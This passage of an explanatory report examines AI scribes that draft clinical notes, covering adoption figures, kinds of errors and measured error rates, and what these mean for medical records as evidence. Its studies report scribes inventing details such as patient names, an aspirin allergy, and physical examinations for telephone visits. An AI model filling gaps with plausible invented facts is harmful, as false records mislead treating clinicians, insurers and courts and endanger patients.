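# AI-drafted clinical notes and the reliability of the medical record as evidence

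## What a clinical note is, how AI drafts one, and who relies on it

A clinical note is the written account of a medical visit that a clinician signs and files in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds notes, orders, test results and lists of drugs and diagnoses. Clinicians used to write these notes themselves, by typing or dictating. Many now leave the first draft to an AI scribe, software that records the visit, transcribes it and drafts a note with a language model. AI scribes entered American clinics in 2023 and 2024 and spread widely in 2025 and 2026, according to *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts. The clinician still edits the draft and signs it. People who were not at the visit then rely on the signed note, including other clinicians, insurers, courts and the developers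 of later AI models.

In a report on AI scribes, Good Morning America described an ordinary 30-minute visit in which a patient named Urban had rheumatoid arthritis, hot flashes, and other things to discuss. At the end, her doctor showed her the note the software had drafted, which was sorted into her medical history, the findings of the physical exam, and an assessment and treatment plan. It covered her questions and the doctor's answers, and she could read it again at home on the patient portal. Urban, one of the few people who could judge the note because she had been at the visit, thought it was very thorough.

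### The parts of a note

Many American notes follow the SOAP order, which stands for Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. The four parts draw on different kinds of knowledge, as some invented lines for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis show.

| Part | What it contains | Whose knowledge it rests on | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| History (subjective) | What the patient reported | The patient's | "Morning stiffness lasts about 20 minutes." |
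| Examination (objective) | What the clinician saw, felt or measured | The clinician's senses and instruments | "No swelling in the wrists." |
| Assessment | What the clinician concluded | The clinician's judgment | "Arthritis well controlled." |
| Plan | What the clinician ordered, prescribed or advised | The clinician's decision | "Continue methotrexate. Repeat blood tests in three months." |

These lines can be false in different ways. The first is a faithful record if the patient gave that answer, even if the patient misjudged the time. The second is true only if somebody examined the wrists. An assessment can be mistaken and still be an honest record of what the doctor thought that day. The plan is the easiest part to verify later because a reader can compare it with the orders and prescriptions elsewhere in the EHR.

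In practice, the parts of a note overlap. A rheumatologist's slides, published by the National Academies, compare a typical history from before the scribe with a typical one from after. The old one listed two skin lesions, normal blood pressure at home, and some joint pain, "clearly activity associated", in a few clipped lines. That last phrase sounds like the doctor's judgment, though it is in the section for the patient's report. The new one begins with the patient's trip to Asia to visit family. It then describes how she tried cutting her dose of Cellcept, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to 500 mg a day, grew more tired, and went back to 1000 mg. The new version gives a later reader more information, but it also contains more details that could be wrong.

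### From conversation to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes AI drafting as a series of stages, each working only from the previous stage's output. Information lost at an early stage stays out of the note unless the clinician adds it back by hand.

The process begins when the clinician starts a recording, often on a phone. The device measures the microphone's electrical signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Some products save the result as a file, while others process it as it arrives, so a complete recording may never exist. The audio omits anything silent, such as a wince, a finger pointing at the sore joint, the feel of a swollen wrist, or a diagnosis that the doctor considered and dropped without mentioning it. The physical examination is affected most, because the software has nothing from which to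 draft that part of the note unless the clinician speaks the findings aloud.

Next, speech recognition software looks for the words that most probably produced the patterns in the signal. Fast, accented or overlapping speech can have several plausible readings, but the transcript normally keeps only one and omits the tone of voice or hesitation that might have helped a listener choose. Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* reports two such errors, both caught by Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto. Haque said the scribe recorded that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink.

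The software also has to work out who was speaking. It groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or companion. Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, identifies speakers and languages word by word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. If a label is wrong, the transcript attributes the words to the wrong person, so a doctor's question about chest pain can become the patient's complaint, or a father's heart attack the patient's own. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six scribes for primary care, rates two of them "poor" with multiple speakers.

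A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note. Following instructions about format, it builds the text piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation. It selects, shortens and sorts the conversation into the parts of a note. The draft usually keeps the clinical gist but mostly loses the patient's own wording, the order in which things came up and who raised them. The model can also introduce a fabrication (often called a hallucination), which is a statement that nothing said or done in the visit supports. A draft that contains one still reads smoothly. In the primary care comparison, five of the six scribes averaged less than a minute to produce a draft after a 15-minute visit. In early versions of these tools, a person at an outside company typically checked the recording, transcript and note first, but newer versions skip that step (Gerke and Simon, 2025, *How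 Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*).

That leaves the clinician to read the draft, correct it and add what the microphone missed. The amount of work varies. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* found the tool valuable for taking notes but added that "it simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing". According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the scribe in Stanford's emergency department filled four sections (history, examination, results, and assessment and plan) that physicians could embed in their existing templates. Templates often add auto-populated text, which the template or the EHR inserts without the clinician writing it. A finished note can therefore mix sentences from a model, a template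 and a doctor, and a reader may have no way to tell them apart.

When the clinician signs the draft, it becomes a signed note, and the clinician becomes responsible for all of it. The Stanford notes also had a section to document that the clinician had notified the patient and reviewed the text. The EHR keeps an audit trail, an automatic log of who opened, wrote, changed or signed what, and when.

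Most American institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, chiefly for fear of malpractice suits, and many never receive the audio, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog's repost of an article from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Practice varies by vendor, and Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, note that no common standard governs how commercial scribes handle audio, transcripts and notes. They add that deleting the audio immediately makes it impossible to check the transcript later. Gerke and Simon point out that a physician who suspects an error after that has only memory to rely on.

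After the recording of a visit is deleted, the record contains a signed note and no recording, much as it did before AI drafting. A doctor who signs an AI draft still witnessed the visit, but is agreeing to an account that software composed instead of writing one from memory. The signature looks the same whether the doctor read every line or skimmed.

### Who relies on the note, and for what

Other clinicians are the first group that relies on the note, since they treat the patient based on what it says. They take it as proof of the patient's condition, including which drugs the patient takes, which allergies the patient has, and what the last doctor found and ruled out. Some of them now get this information through AI-generated summaries. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 national survey and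 found that 33 percent of hospitals used generative AI to summarize charts for nursing handoffs and 26 percent used it when a patient moved between care settings. If a signed note misdescribes a visit, the error can reach the next nurse through one of these summaries.

Payers, meaning private insurers and public programs such as Medicare, treat the note as proof that a service took place, that the patient needed it, and that the visit was as complex as billed. In the same survey, 45 percent of hospitals used generative AI to produce or suggest billing codes from the chart, so AI may draft the note and then propose what to charge for the visit.

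Courts may see the note years later, when the people involved remember little. Lawyers offer it to show what the patient reported, what the clinician found and advised, and when. A lawyer can also argue that an examination missing from the note never happened. If recordings or transcripts still exist, a party to a complaint or malpractice case could ask for them. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* calls for clearer policies on what counts as the official record. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says in *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* that hospitals have to decide whether transcripts, prompts and confidence scores are part of the legal medical record.

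Model developers use notes in bulk. Some pair notes with visit transcripts and treat each note as a correct record of the conversation. Others, who want to predict disease, treat the diagnosis in each note as the correct answer. These developers were not present at the visits and are unlikely to check many of the notes. Many notes are available partly because HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, stops applying once a hospital has properly removed the identifying details. Gerke and Simon observe that the hospital may then share the data with third parties.

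Patients also read their notes, as Urban did, and can spot errors that all of these other readers would miss. Gerke and Simon suggest that providers tell patients about their right to correct the record, but warn against making patients feel responsible for catching mistakes.

### Hearsay, and why courts trust medical records anyway

Suppose a patient sues over a missed heart attack, and the doctor's note of the visit contains the words "denies chest pain". The doctor's lawyer offers the note to prove that the doctor asked about chest pain and the patient said no. The note is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it states is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, because the writer was not under oath when making the statement, the jury could not watch the writer's face, and lawyers cannot cross-examine a document.

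Courts still often admit medical records. Clinicians write notes routinely for every patient, soon after the visit while they still remember it, and almost never with a lawsuit in mind. They have a duty to be accurate and a strong practical reason to be, since the next treatment may depend on what they wrote. A document written this way seems more likely to be true than one written for a trial. The law's exceptions for records build on this idea, though their conditions are more exact.

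AI scribes fit part of the reasoning, because they can draft a note for every visit within a minute or so, while a tired doctor might not catch up on charts until late at night. They fit the rest less well, because software has no professional duty and did not witness the examination. Only the clinician who signs the note can stand behind it with both a duty and a memory of the visit, so much depends on how carefully that clinician read the draft.

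### Four things "integrity" can mean

The "integrity" of a medical record may refer to any of four properties. Accuracy means that the note's statements match what happened. Completeness means that the note includes what mattered in the visit. Authenticity means that the document is the one the clinician signed, with no hidden changes since. Authorship concerns who composed the words and who is responsible for them.

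Haque's patient with the two drinks a week shows how a note can have one of these qualities and lack another. If Haque had missed the mistake and signed, the note would have been authentic but wrong. Nobody would have tampered with it, and the audit trail would have shown the right signature at the right time. If the scribe had left the drinking out altogether, every remaining line might have been accurate, but the note would have been incomplete. That fault is harder to notice because nothing on the page indicates that something is missing. Omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors in one simulated test of five scribes that Kuhn cites. Even after Haque had corrected everything, the question of authorship would remain, because Haque did not write many of the sentences above the signature.

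How much it matters who worded a note depends on the reader. A pharmacist with a correct drug list has little reason to care who phrased it, but a cross-examining lawyer may care a great deal, because a doctor who did not choose the words may struggle to explain them. Developers also have reason to care, since a model trained on AI-drafted notes learns partly from another model's output. The audit trail in an electronic health record gives good evidence of a note's authenticity but almost none of its accuracy.

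### How widely clinicians use AI scribes, and why

Hospitals have adopted AI scribes quickly. Richwine and colleagues found that 73 percent of American hospitals used them in 2025, making them the most common use of AI in the survey. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covered only hospitals using Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor, and counted 62.6 percent as adopters in June 2025, including those whose health system was still installing a product. A 2026 survey of health systems put adoption of AI note-taking at 68 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

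The share is much lower among individual physicians. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28 percent of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21 percent in 2024. Among members surveyed by Doximity, a professional network for physicians, 29 percent used AI scribes or similar voice tools by January 2026, up from 20 percent the previous April, though the company cautions that its sample may not represent the profession. A hospital counts as a user even if only some of its doctors use the tool, which probably explains most of the gap between hospitals and physicians. Use was lower in British general practice, where *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14 percent of 1,003 general practitioners were using AI scribes in August 2025 and another 39 percent intended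 to start soon.

Clinicians want the tools because documentation takes up their time and wears them out. The time savings so far are small. A study of five academic medical centers found 16.0 minutes less documentation, 13.4 minutes less total time in the EHR, and about half an extra visit a week, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). Glauser gives the documentation figure as a saving for every eight hours of patient care. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most, but Kuhn notes that after-hours work in the EHR did not fall. Glauser also cites a study of 263 physicians in which the burnout rate dropped from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. Because that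 study compared burnout before and after, it cannot by itself separate the effect of the software from whatever else changed that month.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, they were assigned to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Compared with the usual-care group, physicians with Nabla cut the time they spent in notes by 9.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). Physicians with DAX cut it by 1.7 percent, but the interval ran from a 9.4 percent fall to a 5.9 percent rise, so the result is consistent with no effect. Physicians used DAX in only 33.5 percent of their visits and Nabla in 29.5 percent, so the saving on visits where the scribe was running may have been larger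 than these averages.

Survey scores improved with both products. On the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, physicians gained 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla relative to the control group. Their ratings of task load, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by about 40 and 32 points, although the interval for Nabla just reached zero. Lukac and colleagues treat these results as provisional until larger trials confirm them. The physicians also knew whether they had a scribe and may have felt better partly for that reason. On average, they reported coming across clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale).

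## False statements in AI drafts: kinds, causes and measured rates

Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported finding clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", but it is unclear from that answer what the inaccuracies were or how many notes contained them. Other researchers have counted errors in AI drafts directly, but their results differ widely, partly because "error" can mean anything from a wrong date to an invented physical examination.

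### Kinds of error

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note for the invented arthritis patient described earlier. The draft could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind of error | What happened at the visit | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody examined her wrists | "No swelling in the wrists." |
| Omission | She said she had stopped taking folic acid | Nothing about folic acid |
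| Wrong output | She said her stiffness lasts 20 minutes | "Morning stiffness lasts about two hours." |
| Misattribution | She said her sister has psoriasis | "Patient has psoriasis." |
| Plan recorded as done | The doctor suggested an X-ray next month | "X-ray of both hands performed." |

A fabrication has no source in the visit, while wrong output, misattribution and a plan recorded as done all start from something someone said. An error can fit more than one of these categories. If a patient mentions a temperature she took at home and the draft lists it among the clinic's measurements, the number came from the patient, but the draft records a measurement the clinic never made.

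A fabricated examination finding is worse as evidence than a misheard word. When Nihal Haque's scribe misheard Iran as Iraq, the patient could have corrected the error at a glance, and the source audio would have settled any doubt. "No swelling in the wrists" means that a trained person looked at or felt the joints on a particular day. If nobody did, the next clinician may use the finding as a baseline and conclude that swelling found three months later is new. A court may take it as proof that the doctor examined the joints. A false normal finding is also easy to miss, because most findings in most notes are normal.

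Audio is less helpful for identifying invented examinations, because silence on a recording is consistent with both a real examination and an invented one. Often only the doctor and the patient could say whether the examination happened, and they may have forgotten by the time anyone asks.

### Notes before AI scribes

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors signed notes describing examinations that nobody could confirm. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, measured how often this happened in two American emergency departments. Between 2016 and 2018, observers followed nine resident physicians through 20 visits each. They marked each part of the physical examination on a checklist as they saw it, while two audio recorders captured the conversation. The researchers told the physicians the study was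 about how doctors spend their time, to keep them from writing more careful notes than usual. Three other physicians withdrew their data on privacy grounds after learning the real purpose.

Part of the study examined the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin. Notes typically documented all 14 systems, but the recordings typically supported only five. The audio confirmed 38.5 percent of the systems in the notes. In 97 of 177 notes, the physician had used a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2 percent.

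Documentation of the physical examination was little better. The researchers counted only findings that an observer could have checked, so they included "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies use of a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored". Observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 body systems with such findings, or 53.2 percent. Most of the unconfirmed systems had little to do with the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital problems, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose or throat.

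Physicians may have performed some of the examinations that observers did not confirm. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a subtle maneuver, and a physician might have returned to a patient alone. But missed maneuvers alone would not easily explain why the unconfirmed examinations were so concentrated on body parts unrelated to the visit. Results from nine trainees in one program are also weak evidence about doctors in general.

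Berdahl and colleagues suspected that auto-populated text was the cause. A template can insert a complete normal examination in one click, and the physician must then delete whatever did not happen. A busy physician who checks only the relevant lines would produce roughly the pattern they found. They could not test this because they did not track which sentences came from templates. Human scribes helped with the notes at one of the two hospitals, but the results were about the same at both.

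Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared 49 video-recorded primary care visits at the Department of Veterans Affairs with the clinicians' notes. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner and colleagues, too, considered templates a likely cause. They also describe an earlier study in which actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits. The notes from those visits contained 181 false findings (about 1.7 per visit) and left out 455 true ones (about 4.3 per visit).

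Doctors leave things out of notes more often than they get them wrong. *Lost in transcription* compared recordings of 135 discussions on surgical ward rounds with the patients' case notes. The notes recorded 67.6 percent of the 1,230 major points correctly and 4.1 percent incorrectly, and left out 28.3 percent. Some of the errors were serious. On one round, the team discussed 100 mL from a patient's stomach tube and 20 mL from an abdominal drain, but the note gave 600 mL and 280 mL. In Weiner and colleagues' study, 92 percent of notes included a personal or social concern when the clinician raised it, but only 45 percent did when the patient raised it.

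### What three AI scribes got wrong

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of what AI scribes get wrong. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. The test produced 565 draft notes, most of them from August 2026.

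AI models did nearly all of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 of the possible errors, but only roughly 265 were distinct because several searches often found the same one.

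At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The rate was 21.3 percent for Scribe A, 40.4 percent for Scribe B and 42.3 percent for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the scribes, partly because Scribe A did not have to process audio. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4 percent of notes from the British recordings, compared with 18.3 percent of notes from the scenarios with planted traps.

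None of the scribes had access to a patient's electronic health record, so they had no name, sex or date of birth to draw on. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8 percent (20.8 to 29.0). This figure is only a rough guide to performance in a clinic, where access to a record might prevent some of these errors and introduce others.

The table shows seven of the 17 groups into which the researchers sorted the findings. The counts include repeat detections of the same error.

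| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 33 | The draft gives half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the draft contains only the advice |
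| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026 |
| Remote consultation written up with an examination | 42 | 10 | The draft lists examination findings from a telephone call |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as performed that day |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The draft describes a splint that the clinician had ruled out |

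The telephone consultations matter most for evidence because they rule out the possibility that the doctor examined the patient without saying so. A doctor cannot physically examine a patient by phone, so an examination finding in such a note must be false. During one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible. Scribe C's draft still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Scribes B and C made this kind of mistake in 10 consultations altogether. Fox and colleagues give no rate because they had no reliable list of the other remote consultations.

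The scribes had usually taken something the patient reported and presented it as something the doctor observed. A reviewer who searches the transcript for "rash" will find it and may approve the sentence. But the note then appears to have two sources for the rash, the patient and the doctor, when only the patient reported it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six scribes for primary care, found a similar fault in three products, which put information in the examination findings section although no examination had taken place.

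In the splint case, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, which holds the thumb still, then immediately switched to a wrist brace. Drafts from Scribes A and B still recorded the thumb spica as treatment given, in one case with the words "Thumb spica applied". This is hard to call a fabrication because the clinician did mention the device, and Fox and colleagues could not fit it into any category of the published schemes they used. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that such errors can happen but cannot be used to estimate how often.

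Other drafts recorded things that had only been proposed or asked about as if they had happened. One draft recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the draft recorded that the patient had received this advice at the current visit. If the patient later bled and sued, that line would look like proof of a warning that nobody gave at that visit.

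Of the 617 findings graded for severity, 476 were in the top category, for errors that could plausibly affect treatment or safety. In one of the most dangerous, from a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's draft listed an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack.

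### Where the errors come from

Many fabrications occur where the recording lacks something that clinical notes usually contain, such as a name, an allergy entry or examination findings. A model that predicts likely text may fill in something typical instead. Fox and colleagues found that in every verified identity error, the scribe invented a missing detail when it could have marked the information as unknown. They did not count how often the scribes marked missing information correctly.

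Clear instructions may help prevent false statements. Ian Pun, a family physician in Toronto who built a scribe for his own practice, told Glauser that the scribe does not hallucinate when instructed to use only the transcript and infer nothing. Such instructions would probably stop a scribe from naming a patient after a cancer drug. They are less certain to prevent the telephone error, because the patient's description of a rash is in the transcript and the error is only in filing it under the wrong heading.

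Fox and colleagues attribute all 53 findings of a missing working diagnosis to the design of Scribe A, because every one came from that product, in both of its note formats. Software can also confuse speakers. In the six-scribe comparison, the two products rated "poor" with multiple speakers recorded a third person's statements as the patient's own. A physician in California found a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's.

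An interpreter's mistakes can also end up in AI-drafted notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five scenes between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, with an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes in total. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted out the scenes. In August 2025 the researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes. One carried 11 of the 20 mistakes into its notes and the other 12.

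The two scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the clinician's. For example, when the interpreter told a patient to take Tylenol every four hours, both notes recorded the six hours that the doctor had specified. A reader of either note would not learn that the patient had heard something else. One scribe also recovered a few details that the interpreter had dropped, such as a child's wheezing, presumably from the original Spanish.

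Some of the mistakes became false denials. In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, either of which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well. The doctor would probably not have caught this even in a careful review, having asked about both and heard "no". A doctor writing by hand could have made the same mistake in good faith. Finding it would take someone who understood both languages and had either been at the visit or had the recording.

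Rabotin and colleagues counted such denials as interpreter errors that the scribes had passed on. If the borderline cases count as the scribes' own mistakes, the share of interpreter errors passed on drops from 55 to 45 percent for one scribe and from 60 to 55 percent for the other. Both sets of percentages are rough at best because the test used 20 scripted errors.

### How the review standard changes the count

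The 31.3 percent in Fox and colleagues' census depends heavily on which errors the AI reviewers were told to uphold. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings, but told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to fix before filing the note, even a minor or debatable one. The model upheld 79.0 percent of the proposed errors under this instruction, compared with 9.3 percent under the original instruction to reject whatever it defensibly could.

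The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent under the lenient review, although the notes were the same. That review kept every error the original panel had upheld in this sample and added 889 more. The two rates therefore differ in how strictly they define an error, from one that is hard to dispute to anything worth correcting.

The error rate also depended on which AI reviewed the notes. Working alone under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8 percent of the same notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. The figure of one note in three therefore reflects one strict standard as one panel of models applied it. A buyer told that a scribe has errors in 5 percent of its notes learns very little without knowing how the seller counted them.

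Under strict review, the panel upheld 32.2 percent of proposed errors in doses and measurements, which it could check against a number in the transcript, but only 6.1 percent of proposed omissions and 4.5 percent of proposed cases in which a plan or possibility was recorded as done or definite. To assess the last two kinds, a reviewer must judge what belongs in a note or how firmly somebody spoke, which leaves more grounds for rejection. The census may therefore undercount plans recorded as done, one of the more troublesome errors for a court or an insurer.

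Clinicians checked only a small part of the results. A physician co-author reviewed 21 of the 618 verified findings without knowing their status and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 findings in a separate sample. But the two clinicians also judged as real all 13 proposed errors that the researchers had mixed in after the panel rated them important and then rejected them. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever an AI system had flagged. Between them, they rejected only one of 46 items, which is too few rejections to tell which explanation is right.

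The researchers did the work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they stand to gain if buyers worry about the accuracy of scribes. They used none of its commercial products in the study and have published their prompts, the AI reviewers' verdicts and evidence from the transcripts. They withheld the scribes' names and the full notes, citing the products' terms of service. Others can repeat the method on products they choose but cannot recheck the scores of Scribes A, B and C.

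### Counts from other tests

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, tested AI scribes when choosing which to approve. It sent every bidder two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. All 20 approved vendors made errors. Nine fabricated information, including a statement of "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses, and some added referrals or blood tests to the treatment plan. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

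These figures count vendors, so 9 of 20 does not mean that a note had a 45 percent chance of containing a fabrication. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained one. The test conditions also favored the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and sent in the best result. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

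Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, saying its mandatory and technical requirements together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, to consider live demonstrations, and to look into making clinicians confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note.

Physicians objected that the audit made scribes look worse than they are. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop an AI scribe, told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since. The age of the tests is a good reason not to apply Ontario's numbers to current products, but the census still found wrong drugs and invented examinations in notes from the summer of 2026. Li also stressed that physicians are responsible for checking every note, as they were with dictation.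 Ontario's audit measured the errors in drafts but did not measure how many of those errors physicians miss.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes from their own visits. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports omissions in 18 percent of the rated drafts, fabrications in 11.5 percent, and information from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 percent. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problems. In 5.3 percent, the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if it stayed in the note, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

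These physicians had an advantage over reviewers who work from transcripts, because they remembered which examinations they had done in silence. But they were volunteers, most rated fewer drafts than the organizers had requested, and they may have read quickly.

They also rated errors by the risk to patients, which can be very different from an error's importance as evidence. One draft contained advice about substance abuse that the clinician had never given. The physician reasonably rated its severity zero because it was unlikely to hurt anyone. But in a dispute over whether the clinician had warned the patient, that sentence could be the most important one in the note.

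UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarizes a study by Veterans Health Administration researchers, led by Ashok Reddy. The researchers gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, and the AI notes did worse on accuracy, thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

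This is strong evidence that clinicians can write better notes than current scribes when they set out to, but weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because a clinician writing for a study may take more care than one with a full waiting room. The raters scored general quality and did not count false statements. They used a version of the PDQI-9, a standard scale for judging medical notes, which can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two PDQI-9 ratings of the same emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, which is close to no agreement. Averaging over 30 raters should reduce that problem.

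### Which rates can be compared

Some published rates look far apart only because some are per sentence and others are per note. Asgari and colleagues (2025), a team with ties to a vendor, found fabrications in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes, according to Fox and colleagues. A census found errors in a third of the notes it covered. A small rate per sentence can produce a large rate per note. If a note has 40 sentences and each has an independent 1.47 percent chance of being a fabrication, about 45 percent of such notes would contain at least one. The real share would probably be lower because fabrications tend to cluster in the same notes.

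The share of errors counted as omissions also depends on what reviewers look for. Omissions made up 86.3 percent of the errors in Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, and 23.1 percent in the three-scribe census. In the ChatGPT-4 study, two clinical experts listed the key facts that each note should contain and then scored the notes against that list, a method that is bound to turn up missing facts. The census panel rejected most proposed omissions. In a quarter of the 40 rejections audited, the panel had rejected the omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The review method does not account for the whole gap, because the products differ too. When Biro and colleagues (2025) tested two scribes with the same reviewers, omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's.

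The census and the California pilot can be compared on one measure, the share of notes with an omission, which was 15.4 percent in the census and 18 percent in the pilot. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since a panel of AI models judged one set of notes and the treating physicians judged the other.

These figures don't show whether AI drafts are more or less truthful than the notes they replace. That comparison requires the same reviewers to apply the same standard to AI and human notes from the same visits. Fox and colleagues cite one such study, by Palm and colleagues (2025), who all had ties to the scribe's vendor. They reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes. Their reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, so the result doesn't show how many fabrications there were or how serious they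 were. Together with the Veterans Health Administration's results, it suggests that unedited AI drafts are somewhat worse than notes clinicians write themselves, though the gap looks modest next to the number of errors in both.

The census is not comparable with the 46.8 percent of documented examinations that observers could not confirm in the emergency departments, because the census counts notes with any important error and the emergency department figure counts body systems. The emergency physicians had also signed their notes, whereas no clinician had yet had a chance to correct the AI scribes' drafts.

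In the California pilot, 143 of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data (14.9 percent) entered the record exactly as the scribe wrote them. Physicians may have read these drafts closely and found nothing to fix, which is plausible given that two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problems. The editing data do not show whether physicians read the unchanged drafts carefully or did not read them.

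## How copying spreads a false statement through a patient's record

If a clinician signs a draft without noticing an error, other people can copy the error into later notes. Doctors and nurses reuse a lot of old text, often for good reasons, so a false sentence about one visit can appear in the note for another visit years later.

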